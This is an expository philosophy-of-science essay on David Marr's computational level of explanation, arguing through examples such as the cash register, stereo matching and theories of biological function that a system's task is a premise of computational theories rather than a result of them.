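# Marr's Computational Level and the Goals It Presupposes

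## Marr's three levels of explanation

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who studied vision. People outside that field know him mainly for proposing that to understand a system that processes information, whether a brain or a machine, we need three accounts of it: what the system computes and why that computation suits its task, the steps by which it computes, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr called these accounts levels and put the first at the top. He set out the scheme most fully in *Vision* (1982), published after his death, which drew many researchers into computational neuroscience.

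Marr trained at Cambridge, where his early work was an ambitious theory of memory, with detailed models of how the cerebellum, neocortex and hippocampus might store patterns (Sejnowski, *David Marr*, 1991). In 1973 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert invited him to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he turned to vision. He fell ill, wrote *Vision* a few years sooner than he had planned, and died in Boston on November 17, 1980, at 35. His collaborator Tomaso Poggio, in *Marr's Approach to Vision* (1981), credited the foundations of the computational approach to biological vision largely to Marr alone.

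### Describing neurons and explaining them

Marr entered neuroscience at a hopeful time, when better amplifiers had let researchers record from single neurons. In 1953 Horace Barlow reported that certain cells in the frog's retina fire vigorously when a small dark disc moves about in front of them. An intact frog shown the same disc turns toward it, jumps and snaps, so "bug detectors" was a natural name for the cells. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars at particular orientations, and in 1972 Charles Gross and his colleagues found cells that seemed to respond to hands. Barlow concluded that describing what single nerve cells transmit, and how they respond to one another, is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Marr quoted this with affection and admitted that he had been "fully caught up in this excitement."

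By the early 1970s he had lost faith in it. Suppose, he wrote, that somebody found the "grandmother cell" of neuroscientists' jokes, which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. The discovery would establish that the cell exists, but not why a brain should have one or how to build it out of the cells that physiologists had already found. Marr thought that people who understood how to recognize a hand could program a computer to do it, and finding a hand detector had not enabled anyone to do that. In a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he complained that neurophysiologists knew much about the individual neuron but "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose."

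Labels such as "edge detector" also made the job look easier than it was. Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, recalls a 1966 summer project in which MIT undergraduates were supposed to build a significant part of a visual system. The field took years to get beyond scenes of toy blocks. Edges are hard to detect because textured surfaces produce many false ones, and real ones fade in and out along their length. The labels themselves were also doubtful. Marr pointed out that a cell that responds to a blob will often respond to a line, an edge or two blobs as well, so its firing alone does not establish that a blob is there.

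### The cerebellum theory

Marr acknowledged that his own early work had the same gap. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has unusually regular wiring, and in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969) he proposed what this wiring does. The only output of the cerebellar cortex comes from large neurons called Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives one powerful fiber from a cell in the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. It also receives signals indirectly from several thousand other fibers, which carry information about the body's actions and surroundings.

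Marr assumed that each olive cell stands for one elemental movement. While an animal rehearses an action, the olive cell fires whenever the brain commands that movement. Meanwhile, the other fibers deliver a pattern to the Purkinje cell that represents the movement's context, and the connections active at that moment grow stronger. After enough rehearsal, the context alone fires the Purkinje cell, which triggers the movement. The movement then produces the context for the next one, so the action proceeds without detailed instructions.

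For this to work, the Purkinje cell must distinguish similar contexts. Marr proposed that the small granule cells along the indirect route help separate them, because each fires only when a particular handful of incoming fibers are active together. Two patterns that share 80 percent of their active fibers share only about 41 percent of their possible groups of four (0.8 to the fourth power), so the patterns are much less alike when they reach the Purkinje cell. Marr estimated that each Purkinje cell could learn more than 200 patterns.

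When he wrote *Vision* a decade later, Marr still thought that something like this might be correct, but he was disappointed that it gave so little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. Such a person would learn from the theory that they would need a large, simple memory at some point, "but it did not say why, nor what that memory should contain."

Marr had named a purpose in 1969, when he wrote that the theory implied "the purpose of the cerebellum is to learn motor skills," an idea he credited to the physiologist Giles Brindley. So the complaint concerns a missing analysis of what a nervous system has to work out to move a limb well, and therefore of which contexts are worth storing. The storage mechanism could not supply that analysis. In the same paper Marr described two ways of connecting the cerebellum to the rest of the nervous system, one suited to learning actions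 and the other to keeping posture and balance, and the wiring of the cerebellar cortex was consistent with both.

### The levels and their questions

Marr and Poggio worked out their levels of explanation in long discussions in the spring of 1976. Poggio (2012) recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* that they began from a paper on the fly's visual system in which he and Werner Reichardt had distinguished circuits, algorithms and behavior. Marr insisted on replacing behavior with computation. This changed the subject from what the fly does to the problem that its visual system solves in doing it.

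The memo that came out of these talks, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), described four "nearly independent" levels. The lower two were particular mechanisms, such as adders and memories, and their components, such as transistors or neurons. In *Vision*, Marr combined these two, which left three levels. The table gives Marr's questions for each level, with the Fourier transform as an example from his 1976 working paper. The transform breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies.

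| Level | Marr's questions | The Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|
| Computational level | "What is the goal of the computation, why is it appropriate," and by what strategy can a system carry it out? | The mathematical theory of the transform, which holds however one calculates it |
| Algorithmic level | What represents the input and the output, and "what is the algorithm for the transformation?" | The fast Fourier transform, a serial digital procedure, or a parallel method based on optics |
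| Implementation level | "How can the representation and algorithm be realized physically?" | Digital memory, adders and multipliers, or a laser and photographic plates |

Marr's three levels are analyses of the same mechanism, and a scientist can ask all three sets of questions about one small circuit. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that these differ from the levels biologists often describe, which are ordered by size, with molecules at one level, cells above them and whole animals higher still.

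Different phenomena need to be explained at different levels. The afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb is mostly a matter of physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain must have two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the fact that the drawing fits two different solid shapes equally well.

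### Why the top level comes first

Marr argues for starting at the computational level because the computation does not depend on the algorithm or the hardware. The choice of algorithm, however, depends on both the computation and the hardware, since some procedures suit neurons and others suit silicon. In the question-and-answer chapter of *Vision*, Marr calls the computation "rather independent" of the other levels, arguing that the task alone determines it. His best-known illustration is bird flight, which nobody can understand by studying only feathers. One needs to understand aerodynamics first, and then the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense.

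Many algorithms can carry out the same computation, and very different devices can run the same algorithm. Marr gives the example of a machine that two programmers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe by the same unbeatable method that other people had programmed into ordinary computers. In his own research, he and Poggio published an algorithm in 1976 for matching the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, so in 1979 they published a different algorithm but kept their computational theory of the problem.

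Marr considered how independent the levels are by imagining a skeptic's objection. The skeptic suggests that there might be two theories of how to do a job, one much better than the other, and that neurons might be able to manage only the worse one. Work on the better theory might then seem wasted. Marr conceded that such a case had probably already arisen with the recovery of shape from shading, which people do poorly and perhaps by crude assumptions. He still thought the better theory was worth having as background for finding the "poor man's version" that people use. The brain may therefore do something other than the good solution that an analysis of the task can reveal.

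Sejnowski warns against reading the independence claim apart from Marr's practice, since Marr uses biological facts on almost every page of *Vision*, both as inspiration and as a check. Poggio came to think that the connections between levels needed more emphasis than the gaps. Both points are compatible with the asymmetry, which concerns what the computation depends on, not where a scientist may look for clues to it.

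### Three meanings of "function"

Writers in this area use the word "function" for three different things, and a car's navigation unit is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

The navigation unit's computed function is a mapping from a map, a starting point and a destination to a route. One could list every input and its output without mentioning drivers or why anybody travels. The unit's purpose is to get people where they want to go. Having a purpose makes it possible for the unit to fail. If it sends a tall truck toward a low bridge, it has failed, even though it returned exactly the route that follows from its program and map. An objective function is a quantity that a system is modeled as maximizing or minimizing. For the navigation unit, this might be estimated travel time.

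Each of these can change while another stays the same. In a town where all traffic moves at one speed, a program that minimizes distance and a program that minimizes time will return the same routes, except in ties, so two objective functions share one computed function. A manufacturer could instead store every route in advance. The unit would then only look up the answer, without minimizing anything as it ran, although an engineer could still model it as minimizing time. A city planner might run the same program on simulated drivers to find out which streets will clog. The mapping and the objective function would be unchanged, but the purpose would be new. The truck driver is still stuck at the bridge even though the program may have found the quickest route.

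Writers shift easily between these senses of "function". Bechtel and Shagrir mean a mapping when they write of the function that a neural circuit computes, while Marr meant a purpose when he wrote in 1969 that Brindley had suggested motor learning as the function of the cerebellum.

A current application of Marr's scheme relies on the third sense. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply all three levels to the systems behind chatbots. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, which for most of the training is to predict the next piece of a text. They therefore expect a model to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. They report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when it was 29.

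They describe that objective as the function the system "is optimized to perform," and they can begin with it because people wrote it down, which nobody did for the cerebellum. Marr's argument that the task determines the computation assumes that the task is already settled. This is more or less true of a navigation unit, because its manufacturer knows what it was built to do. Poggio later proposed adding learning and evolution above the computational level, to explain how an organism comes to perform its computations. A history of that kind is not in itself a goal, though some philosophers hold that the right history of natural selection would supply one. Edelman describes Marr's top level as concerned with "questions of purpose and utility," and something has to make the answers to those questions true. If an explanation of a brain circuit has to start from the circuit's goal, we need to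 know what fixes that goal.

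## What a computational theory contains and where the goal enters

A theory at the computational level has a "what" part, which specifies the function the system computes, and a "why" part, which shows that this function suits the system's task. Showing this presupposes that the system has a task, so a goal must enter the theory somewhere. Where it enters is easiest to see in a machine whose goal nobody disputes.

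### The cash register

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, explains the two parts with a supermarket cash register. What the register does is add: it takes the prices 3 and 4 and returns 7. Marr then asks why it adds and does not, say, multiply. His answer is that people already have a sense of how prices ought to combine into a bill, and that four rules capture it:

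1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as buying just the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference to the total.
4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication breaks the first rule immediately, because an empty bag priced at 0 would reduce any bill to nothing.

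An engineer who took the register apart could learn that it adds, and how, but not that customers deserve their money back when they return something. The rules describe fair dealing between a shop and its customers, and they hold because of what a shop is for. They would change if the shop did business differently. Under a three-for-two offer, for example, a customer who splits three identical items between two piles loses the discount, so the rule about piles fails. The same register, still adding up prices, will now overcharge because addition no longer suits the job.

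Marr thought that the four rules also settled which operation the register should perform. He called it a mathematical theorem that they define addition. They do not. Suppose that a register combined two prices x and y by the formula

∛(x³ + y³),

that is, by cubing each price, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. Combining x with 0 gives back x. Swapping x and y changes nothing. Three prices come to the cube root of x³ + y³ + z³ however one groups them. A refund enters as −x, whose cube cancels x³ and leaves 0. The formula obeys all four rules, yet it charges about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together, since 27 + 64 = 91 and the cube root of 91 is 4.498. Fifth powers, seventh powers and endlessly many other transformations would pass the same test.

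Taken literally, the rule about piles does exclude the cube root. A customer who pays $3 for one pile and $4 for the other has paid $7, and the rule requires a single bill to come to the same amount. But this reading gets addition from the way the customer's payments add up, and the rules were supposed to derive addition. Marr himself calls the rule associativity, the principle that grouping makes no difference, and the cube-root formula satisfies that principle.

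The cube-root formula is exactly right for a foundry that melts down two metal cubes and casts all the metal as one cube. If the original edges are 3 and 4 centimeters, the new edge is about 4.50 centimeters. The order and grouping of the cubes make no difference to the result. Melting a cube together with nothing leaves its size unchanged, and taking out as much metal as was put in leaves nothing. All four rules are true of both the foundry and the shop, so they cannot be what makes addition right for the shop and wrong for the foundry.

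The shop also needs the rule that k copies of an item cost k times its price. The cube-root formula violates it, since eight $1 items would cost $2 instead of $8. With this rule in place, addition follows for whole-number prices. An item priced at 3 costs the same as three items priced at 1, and an item priced at 4 costs the same as four of them. Because grouping makes no difference, buying both costs the same as buying seven items priced at 1, which is 7. Real prices are whole numbers of cents, so this covers every ordinary bill.

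The extra rule, like the others, comes from the purpose of the register. Shops usually charge by the item, and someone who did not know what the register was for would have no reason to impose the rule. Choosing the rules is a way of stating the goal in detail. The rules already contain the goal, which is why the derivation of addition can seem not to need one.

### Stereo matching

In vision, many of the constraints are facts about the physical world rather than rules about how things ought to go, so the goal is easier to distinguish from them. A good example is getting depth from two eyes. Because our eyes are a few centimeters apart, an object's image falls in a slightly different position in each. The brain can use this difference, called disparity, to estimate how far away the object is.

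Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, divide the measurement of disparity into three steps: selecting a spot on a surface in one image, finding the same spot in the other image, and measuring the difference in position. The second step is the hard one. People can do it even with random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like meaningless speckle to either eye alone but produce shapes at different depths when each eye sees one of them. These images contain no recognizable objects to match, so in principle any dot in one image could match many dots in the other.

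Suppose each eye sees four marks. Each mark in the left eye's image could match any of the four in the right eye's, which makes 16 possible pairings. Only four are correct and the other 12 are "false targets," but the two images alone don't determine which are which.

Marr and Poggio solve the problem by bringing in two facts about matter. A given point on a surface is in only one place at a time. Matter also comes in cohesive objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. These are environmental constraints, regularities of the outside world that make a computation work. Each one supports a rule for matching:

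- **Uniqueness.** Each mark gets at most one disparity, because it corresponds to something with a single position.
- **Continuity.** Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because only a small part of any image consists of places where one object ends and a more distant one begins.

Under the uniqueness rule, the four left marks can be paired with the four right marks in 24 ways. If the marks are evenly spaced, pairing them in order gives all four the same disparity, which satisfies continuity. Pairing them in reverse order also satisfies uniqueness, but continuity counts against it because the disparities are 3, 1, −1 and −3 steps, as if the marks stood one behind another in a line leading away from the viewer. The two rules together separate correct from false matches better in a larger pattern. If marks occupy a random tenth of the positions, the correct alignment of a patch of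 surface gives every mark in it a partner, while a wrong alignment gives a partner to only about one mark in ten, by chance.

The rules apply only to marks that belong to a definite spot on a surface. In Marr and Poggio's example of a goldfish swimming in a bowl, many points in the image receive light from both the fish and the glass, so they have no single depth. Sharp changes in brightness usually come from one or the other, so they are safer to match. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* adds that uniqueness relies on surfaces generally being opaque.

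The "what" part of the theory is a pairing that obeys uniqueness and continuity. The "why" part is that in a world like ours, such a pairing matches images of the same spot. Marr and Poggio's algorithm, which is separate from this theory, uses a network with a simple processing unit for each possible pairing. Units that would give one mark two different depths inhibit each other, neighboring units at the same depth excite each other, and the network settles into a state that obeys both rules. A complete diagram of these connections would explain how the network arrives at a smooth pairing, but not why a smooth pairing should be correct.

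In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel illustrate the dependence on the environment by imagining a world of spiky surfaces. Disparity there would change abruptly almost everywhere, so there might be no pairing that satisfied continuity. Even if there were one, computing it would not match images of the same spot. A creature with our visual circuits would compute the same function in that world as we do in ours, but this would not solve the matching problem.

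One can also keep the world as it is and change the task. If the only task were to turn both eyes toward whatever lies straight ahead, a single overall disparity for the middle of the image would be enough, and pairing up hundreds of marks would be unnecessary. If the task were to find the outlines of objects, a preference for smooth disparity would be a handicap at the outlines, because disparity jumps there. Facts about matter do not determine which of these tasks a visual system has.

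At the start of their paper, Marr and Poggio say they will begin by "stating the goal of the computation." They derive their two rules from facts about matter, but they do not derive the goal. They also say that the problem they address is not directly related to how the brain extracts disparity. Their theory is about a problem, and applying it to the brain assumes that the brain has to solve that problem.

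### Four readings of the computational level

Marr wrote little in general terms about what belongs at the computational level, so philosophers have had to infer it from his theories of particular visual tasks. They have reached very different conclusions, including about where the goal belongs.

On the most common reading, the computational level describes a task in terms of what the system represents. In edge detection, the task is to get from a representation of light intensities to a representation of the physical edges of objects. William Ramsey and others treat this description as what the algorithmic level should explain. The goal appears in the description of the output. A system that responds to a stripe painted on a wall makes a mistake if its output is supposed to represent the edges of objects, but responds correctly if its output is supposed to represent sharp changes in brightness.

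Shagrir and Bechtel agree that a theory of vision has to explain tasks of this kind, but they doubt that the computational level's main job is to state them. Hubel and Wiesel had found their edge and bar cells long before Marr produced computational theories. If describing what such cells respond to were enough for a computational theory, the computational level would be trivial. Daniel Dennett, who accepts the common reading, considered "computational" a misleading name for the level. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that it is misleading only if that reading is correct.

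Frances Egan takes almost the opposite view, that the top level specifies only a mathematical function. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992), she supports this with a thought experiment borrowed from Martin Davies, who had used it to argue against the kind of view she defends. In the thought experiment, one creature's visual system contains a part, the "visex," that works out the structure of surfaces from disparity. Another creature's auditory system contains a physically identical part, the "audex," that works out properties of sounds. If the two parts were swapped, both creatures would carry on exactly as before, because the parts are physically the same. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are computationally identical, although one is used for seeing and the other for hearing.

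Egan says that assumptions about the environment, such as the smoothness of surfaces, are built into a mechanism only in the sense that it will succeed if they are true. The same mechanism could exist in an environment where the assumptions were badly false, though creatures that relied on it would probably not live long. In 1992 she held that explaining an organism's success requires adding further assumptions about its normal environment to the computational theory.

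Egan's recent work gives those assumptions a more formal place in the theory. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she counts an "ecological component" as part of a complete computational account. This component consists of general facts about the environment that explain why computing the function is enough, in that environment, for an organism to exercise some ability successfully. She still treats talk of what a neural state represents as a gloss, an informal description that theorists add because it is useful, for instance in sorting the runs of a process into accurate ones and mistakes. On this reading, the goal comes from the ability the theorist set out to explain, not from the mathematics.

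Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat the computational and algorithmic levels alike. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), they argue that functional analyses of mental abilities are sketches of mechanisms with some of the structure left out. When researchers fill in the missing structure, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation, which describes how parts work together to produce a phenomenon. The goal enters when a researcher chooses which phenomenon to explain. A brain does many things at once, including giving off heat, and what belongs in the sketch depends on that choice.

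*Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, by Zednik, quotes Craver's observation that investigators often make that choice by looking for a larger mechanism in which the smaller one has a role. This is good practice, but somebody also has to say what the larger mechanism is for. Shagrir and Bechtel object that the sketch view merges Marr's algorithmic level, which concerns a system's inner workings, with his computational level, which relates the system to its surroundings. Zednik, himself a mechanist, agrees that nobody can answer a "why" question by looking only at the system.

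In their own reading, Shagrir and Bechtel give equal weight to the two parts of the theory. The "what" part is a precise mathematical function, and the "why" part is a match between that function and some relation in the environment. Shagrir had earlier developed this idea in *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010), where he argued that the theory explains by showing that relations among the cells resemble the mathematical relations among the things the cells represent.

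When the head moves, for example, a reflex moves the eyes to compensate, which keeps the image steady on the retina. Experiments have found that the network behind this reflex turns brief signals about the eye's velocity into lasting signals about its position. Position is the integral of velocity, the running total of all the small movements so far, so researchers concluded that the network integrates. Integration is the right operation because the velocity and position of a real eye are related in the same way. Shagrir and Bechtel don't require a perfect match and allow for rough shortcuts that usually work.

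This reading is closest to what Marr and Poggio did with stereo vision. But a match is easy to find, since integration also relates the flow from a tap to the amount of water in a bath. We can ignore the bath because the network has no connection to it, but the same signals may well match several relations among the eyes, the head and the things in view. Shagrir and Bechtel pick out the relevant relation by naming the reflex's task, which is to keep the visual world stable. They say the "why" part explains why a function is appropriate for "the given" task, and the goal enters with that phrase.

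### The task as a premise

The argument that emerges from these examples is short:

1. The "why" part of a computational theory shows that a computed function suits a task T in a particular environment.
2. Suitability is relative to T. The same function, in the same environment, can suit one task and not another.
3. Showing that the function suits T therefore does not establish that T is the system's task.
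4. So T is a premise of the "why" part, not a result of it.

The cube-root formula illustrates the second step. It suits the foundry but not the shop, even though both are in the same town. Proving that the formula gives the correct edge for a recast cube does not establish that any particular machine belongs to a foundry.

Marr's list of questions for the top level includes the goal of the computation, so a complete computational theory will state that goal. But stating a goal is different from deriving it. Suppose somebody notices that a cash register adds, concludes that it is for billing customers, and then explains the addition by the need to bill customers correctly. The explanation may be true, but it is circular unless there is some independent reason to think that the machine is for billing.

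The conclusion is only that working out how well a function fits a task does not establish that the system has that task. The task may still be obvious, as it is at the checkout, or biologists may have excellent independent grounds for it. An unusually good fit might also be evidence that the system has the task.

### Can a purely mathematical theory do without a goal?

Egan's reading seems to avoid any need for a task, because it holds that a computational theory just specifies a mathematical function.

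This looks right for the "what" part, since one can say that a network integrates its input without mentioning eyes. But such a theory cannot explain why integrating is a good thing for the network to do. Egan supplies that explanation in the ecological component, which she describes as explaining the successful exercise of an ability. Success requires a standard that the mathematics does not contain. If the same part could be a visex or an audex, its computational description alone does not determine whether it should be getting surfaces or sounds right.

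Egan is open about this. A reader of her blog post asked how a theorist can select the relevant correlations between brain and world without already having a view of what the system does. She replied that the theorist begins with an ability to be explained. In a frog, the same internal state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. Egan wrote that a theorist might name any of the three, depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its habitat, its survival, or how its prey-catching mechanism works. The reader answered that this puts interpretation first. Egan accepted that theorists describe the ability in terms of meaning, but denied that the explanation must therefore be about meaning too. That is a reasonable defense of her view of representation, but the theorist still starts with the task.

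Even the "what" part may depend on more than the circuit itself. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, considers an electrical gate whose output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for "true," the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for "true," the same gate computes AND, since its output is low only when both inputs are low. He imagines connecting the gate to pressure sensors on the left and right of a robot's gripping surface. With one arrangement of sensors and arm, the output signals pressure on either side, and OR explains what the arm does. With another, it signals pressure on both sides, and AND explains what the arm does. Since the gate is the same in both cases, something outside it must determine which function explains the arm's behavior.

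Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent. Other philosophers appeal to the gate's causal connections with its surroundings, or to the interests of whoever is explaining it. The example weakens the idea that we can finish describing the computation before asking what the system is doing in the world, though it does not prove that the outside fact has to be a goal. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies have raised a similar worry about laboratory practice. They argue that neuroscientists depend on a prior idea of what neural signals are about when they identify the signals that do the computing. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that theorists have to look for something such as a stimulus feature or an aspect of behavior.

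### Can experiments discover the task?

Shagrir and Bechtel have a different reason for not treating tasks as given. They argue that scientists usually discover tasks by observation and experiment, and often revise them while studying the mechanism, as has happened with vision since Marr. They think Marr relied too much on armchair reasoning, and they quote Poggio's 1981 remark that the approach requires only general knowledge about the physical world.

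Their preferred model is the psychologist James J. Gibson, who studied the information that light provides to an animal moving through its normal surroundings. Work in this tradition has produced results that nobody could have reached by general reflection. Lee and Reddish showed in 1981 that the rate at which an image expands specifies the time to impact, even for an accelerating bird, such as a gannet diving into the sea. Warren and Whang varied the size of doorways and found that the light reaching a person's eyes carries information about whether they can walk straight through or must turn sideways.

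All of this is compatible with the argument, because calling something a premise describes its role in an explanation, not how anyone came to believe it. A doctor who explains a dose by the patient's weight uses the weight as a premise, but she still had to weigh the patient because she could not get the weight from the dosage formula.

The gannet result establishes that information about time to impact is available to the bird. Watching gannets dive could establish that they use it. But to conclude that timing the dive is a task of the gannet's visual system, we also need to count a badly timed dive as a failure and not just as another thing gannets sometimes do. Hardly anyone would object to that, but this attributes a goal to the visual system, and that goal does not come from the measurements of light.

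Shagrir and Bechtel describe a case from physiology in which research changed what scientists thought they should be explaining. For about a century, researchers tried to explain the heat that animals produce. They stopped around 1930, when they recognized that heat is a waste product that animals cannot use to do work, and turned to ATP, the molecule in which cells store usable energy. Experiments established that animals cannot run their muscles on heat. But heat is waste only in relation to doing work, since it is the useful product when a mammal shivers to keep warm.

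Psychologists who use rational analysis revise tasks more systematically. They describe a person's problem in terms of probabilities, derive the best possible solution, and compare it with what people do. Zednik reports that when the two disagree, researchers often adjust their description of the task environment until the best solution comes close to the data. Critics call this fitting the model after the fact, while defenders consider it an efficient way to find descriptions that answer "what" and "why" together. The comparison tests several assumptions at once. If people fall short of the model's optimum, they may have a different task, live in a different environment from the one in the model, or be doing the original task badly. Researchers who adjust the task rule out the last possibility, but the mismatch alone cannot justify doing so.

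## What would make it true that a circuit is for something

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat, but nearly everyone would say that it is for pumping and not for thumping. If a computational theory takes a system's task as a premise, some fact has to make that premise true. In the heart's case, that fact has to explain why pumping is its purpose and the noise is not. Philosophers of biology, who usually call purpose "function", have proposed several kinds of fact that might do this.

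The proposals differ in two ways that matter most for brain circuits. Only some allow a part to have a purpose it cannot fulfill, which must be possible for a circuit to make mistakes. They also differ on whether knowing everything about a circuit as it is today would be enough to know what it is for.

### Purposes from past selection

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This correctly excludes the heart's noise, since hearts are not there because they thump. But the definition counts too many effects as functions, as Christopher Boorse pointed out in 1976. Suppose a laboratory hose leaks chlorine, which knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is a consequence of the leak, so by Wright's definition the leak's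 function is to release gas.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) adds the idea of copying, and a leak of this kind is not a copy of earlier leaks. Roughly, an item has the "proper function" of doing F if it was copied from earlier items that did F, the copied features helped them do F, and the item exists because they did F. The proper function of a bodily organ is therefore something its ancestors did that helped to spread the genes responsible for it. An item can also get a proper function from whatever produced it. If a brain mechanism has the job of getting its owner fed, and normally does this by producing new habits, then one of those habits can be for getting food even though no ancestor had it.

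Neander (1991) defines a trait's proper function more briefly, as the effect for which natural selection selected the trait. Both definitions are versions of the selected-effect account.

Millikan's main argument for looking to the past is that a thing can be for something it fails to do. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, and a badly made can opener is still a can opener even if it will never open a can. Ancestry gives a simple explanation. The diseased heart descends from hearts that spread because they pumped, and the disease does not change that. Resemblance to working items can't be the explanation, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. The success of most items of the same kind can't be the explanation either, since a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate.

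Millikan also addresses people who would rather define purposes by what a thing tends to do under normal conditions. A mouse tends to escape from cats, but not under water or without oxygen, so this definition has to specify which conditions are normal for mice. These can't be the average conditions, because if we threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would become those of outer space, where the remaining mouse would mainly tend to explode. They can't be the best conditions for a mouse either, because those would include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that normal conditions have to be something like the ones in which the behavior of past mice helped them survive.

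The account has an odd consequence, which she accepts. Imagine that scattered molecules form an exact duplicate of you by chance. Philosophers often call such a creature Swampman, after Donald Davidson's 1987 version. The duplicate's heart pumps as well as yours, but it is not for pumping, because it has the wrong history. If it stopped, it would not have malfunctioned, because there was nothing it was supposed to do.

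Many people find this absurd. Millikan compares present structure to litmus paper. Litmus paper turning red is an excellent sign of acidity, but it isn't what acidity is. Complicated, useful-looking structure is likewise an excellent sign of purpose, because in the real world nothing gets that way without a history of selection, but it isn't what purpose is. She means her definition to be like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which imaginary cases do not refute.

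This also answers the objection that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Harvey could recognize the heart's purpose without knowing what made it a purpose, just as people could recognize water before chemistry existed. Neander defends the same account but disagrees with Millikan's dismissal of conceptual analysis, the attempt to spell out what people mean by a term. She holds that biology needs a notion of function that allows for success and failure, and that any such notion must include history.

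On the selected-effect account, two circuits with identical synapses could have different purposes if their histories differed. The relevant history can be recent. The philosopher Garson argues that selection also happens inside a single brain. Young animals form more connections than they keep, and the connections compete to survive. In a newborn mammal, for example, several nerve fibers typically reach each muscle fiber, and all but one later withdraw. If a connection outlasted its rivals because of something it did, Garson would count that as its function. A brain circuit could therefore acquire a purpose during an animal's lifetime that did not come from its genes.

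### Roles in a larger system

Explaining why a part exists is different from explaining how a system works. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that philosophers had wrongly assumed that biologists talk about functions to explain why parts exist. He thought that the heart's circulating blood is causally irrelevant to why the heart is there, but that it helps explain the body's ability to move food, oxygen and wastes around.

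Cummins defines a part's function relative to an analysis that explains what a system can do by breaking that capacity down into simpler ones. A part has the function of doing F in the system if it can do F and the analysis correctly explains the system's capacity partly by appeal to the part's doing F. His model is an assembly line. A worker can do many things, such as whistle, but their function on the line is whatever we have to mention to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, the same worker may have a different function for each.

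Cummins saw that the heart's noise was a problem. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and the heart contributes the throb to the overall "circulatory noise." This is a correct analysis of a real capacity, so the heart might seem to have the function of throbbing audibly. Cummins replied that the analysis is hardly worth giving. Such analyses are interesting when simple parts, organized in a complicated way, produce something much more sophisticated than any of them could alone, but here small noises only add up to a bigger noise. He admitted that this makes the matter one of degree, and he allowed that nobody would find it odd to call the heart a noise-maker if its sound helped to explain something in psychology.

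The complexity of a mechanism is a poor guide to its purpose, though. An epileptic seizure can depend on an intricate arrangement of simple cells, and an analysis of it may be as interesting as an analysis of memory. A circuit that helps a seizure spread has a function in that analysis, but few neurologists would say that the circuit is for spreading seizures.

On this account, the duplicate's parts have the same functions as yours, because its heart, for example, contributes to its circulation exactly as yours does. The account has more trouble with failure. A part must be capable of doing F to have the function of doing F, so a heart that has permanently lost the ability to pump no longer has the function of pumping. Cummins mentions in a footnote that a device's function may be to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent them, but only in the sense that its designer intended it to. He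 sets designers aside because brains have none.

Millikan thinks that Cummins has correctly described something other than purpose. Clouds produce rain, which fills the streams and keeps the soil moist, so they function as rain producers in an analysis of the water cycle, but they aren't for anything. If Millikan is right, the causal-role and selected-effect accounts do not compete, and most of what physiologists establish about circuits concerns causal roles. Cummins's claim that functions cannot explain why natural structures are present is harder to defend. Ron McClamrock argues against it in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*. The basic point is that your heart is in your chest partly because your ancestors' hearts pumped and kept them alive long enough to have children, even though its own pumping did not put it there.

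The causal-role account matters for Marr's purposes because it makes roles depend on which capacity somebody wants to explain. Once that capacity is named, a complete description of a present-day circuit and the system around it would settle every question about roles, but the description does not determine which capacity to name.

### Contributions to survival now

One could try to remove that choice by naming the capacity once and for all. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) choose survival in *Functions*. On their definition, something has a biological function when it gives a creature a "survival-enhancing propensity," a tendency that raises the creature's chances of surviving in its natural habitat. The tendency can exist without ever being exercised, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A bee's sting therefore has a function even though most bees never use theirs.

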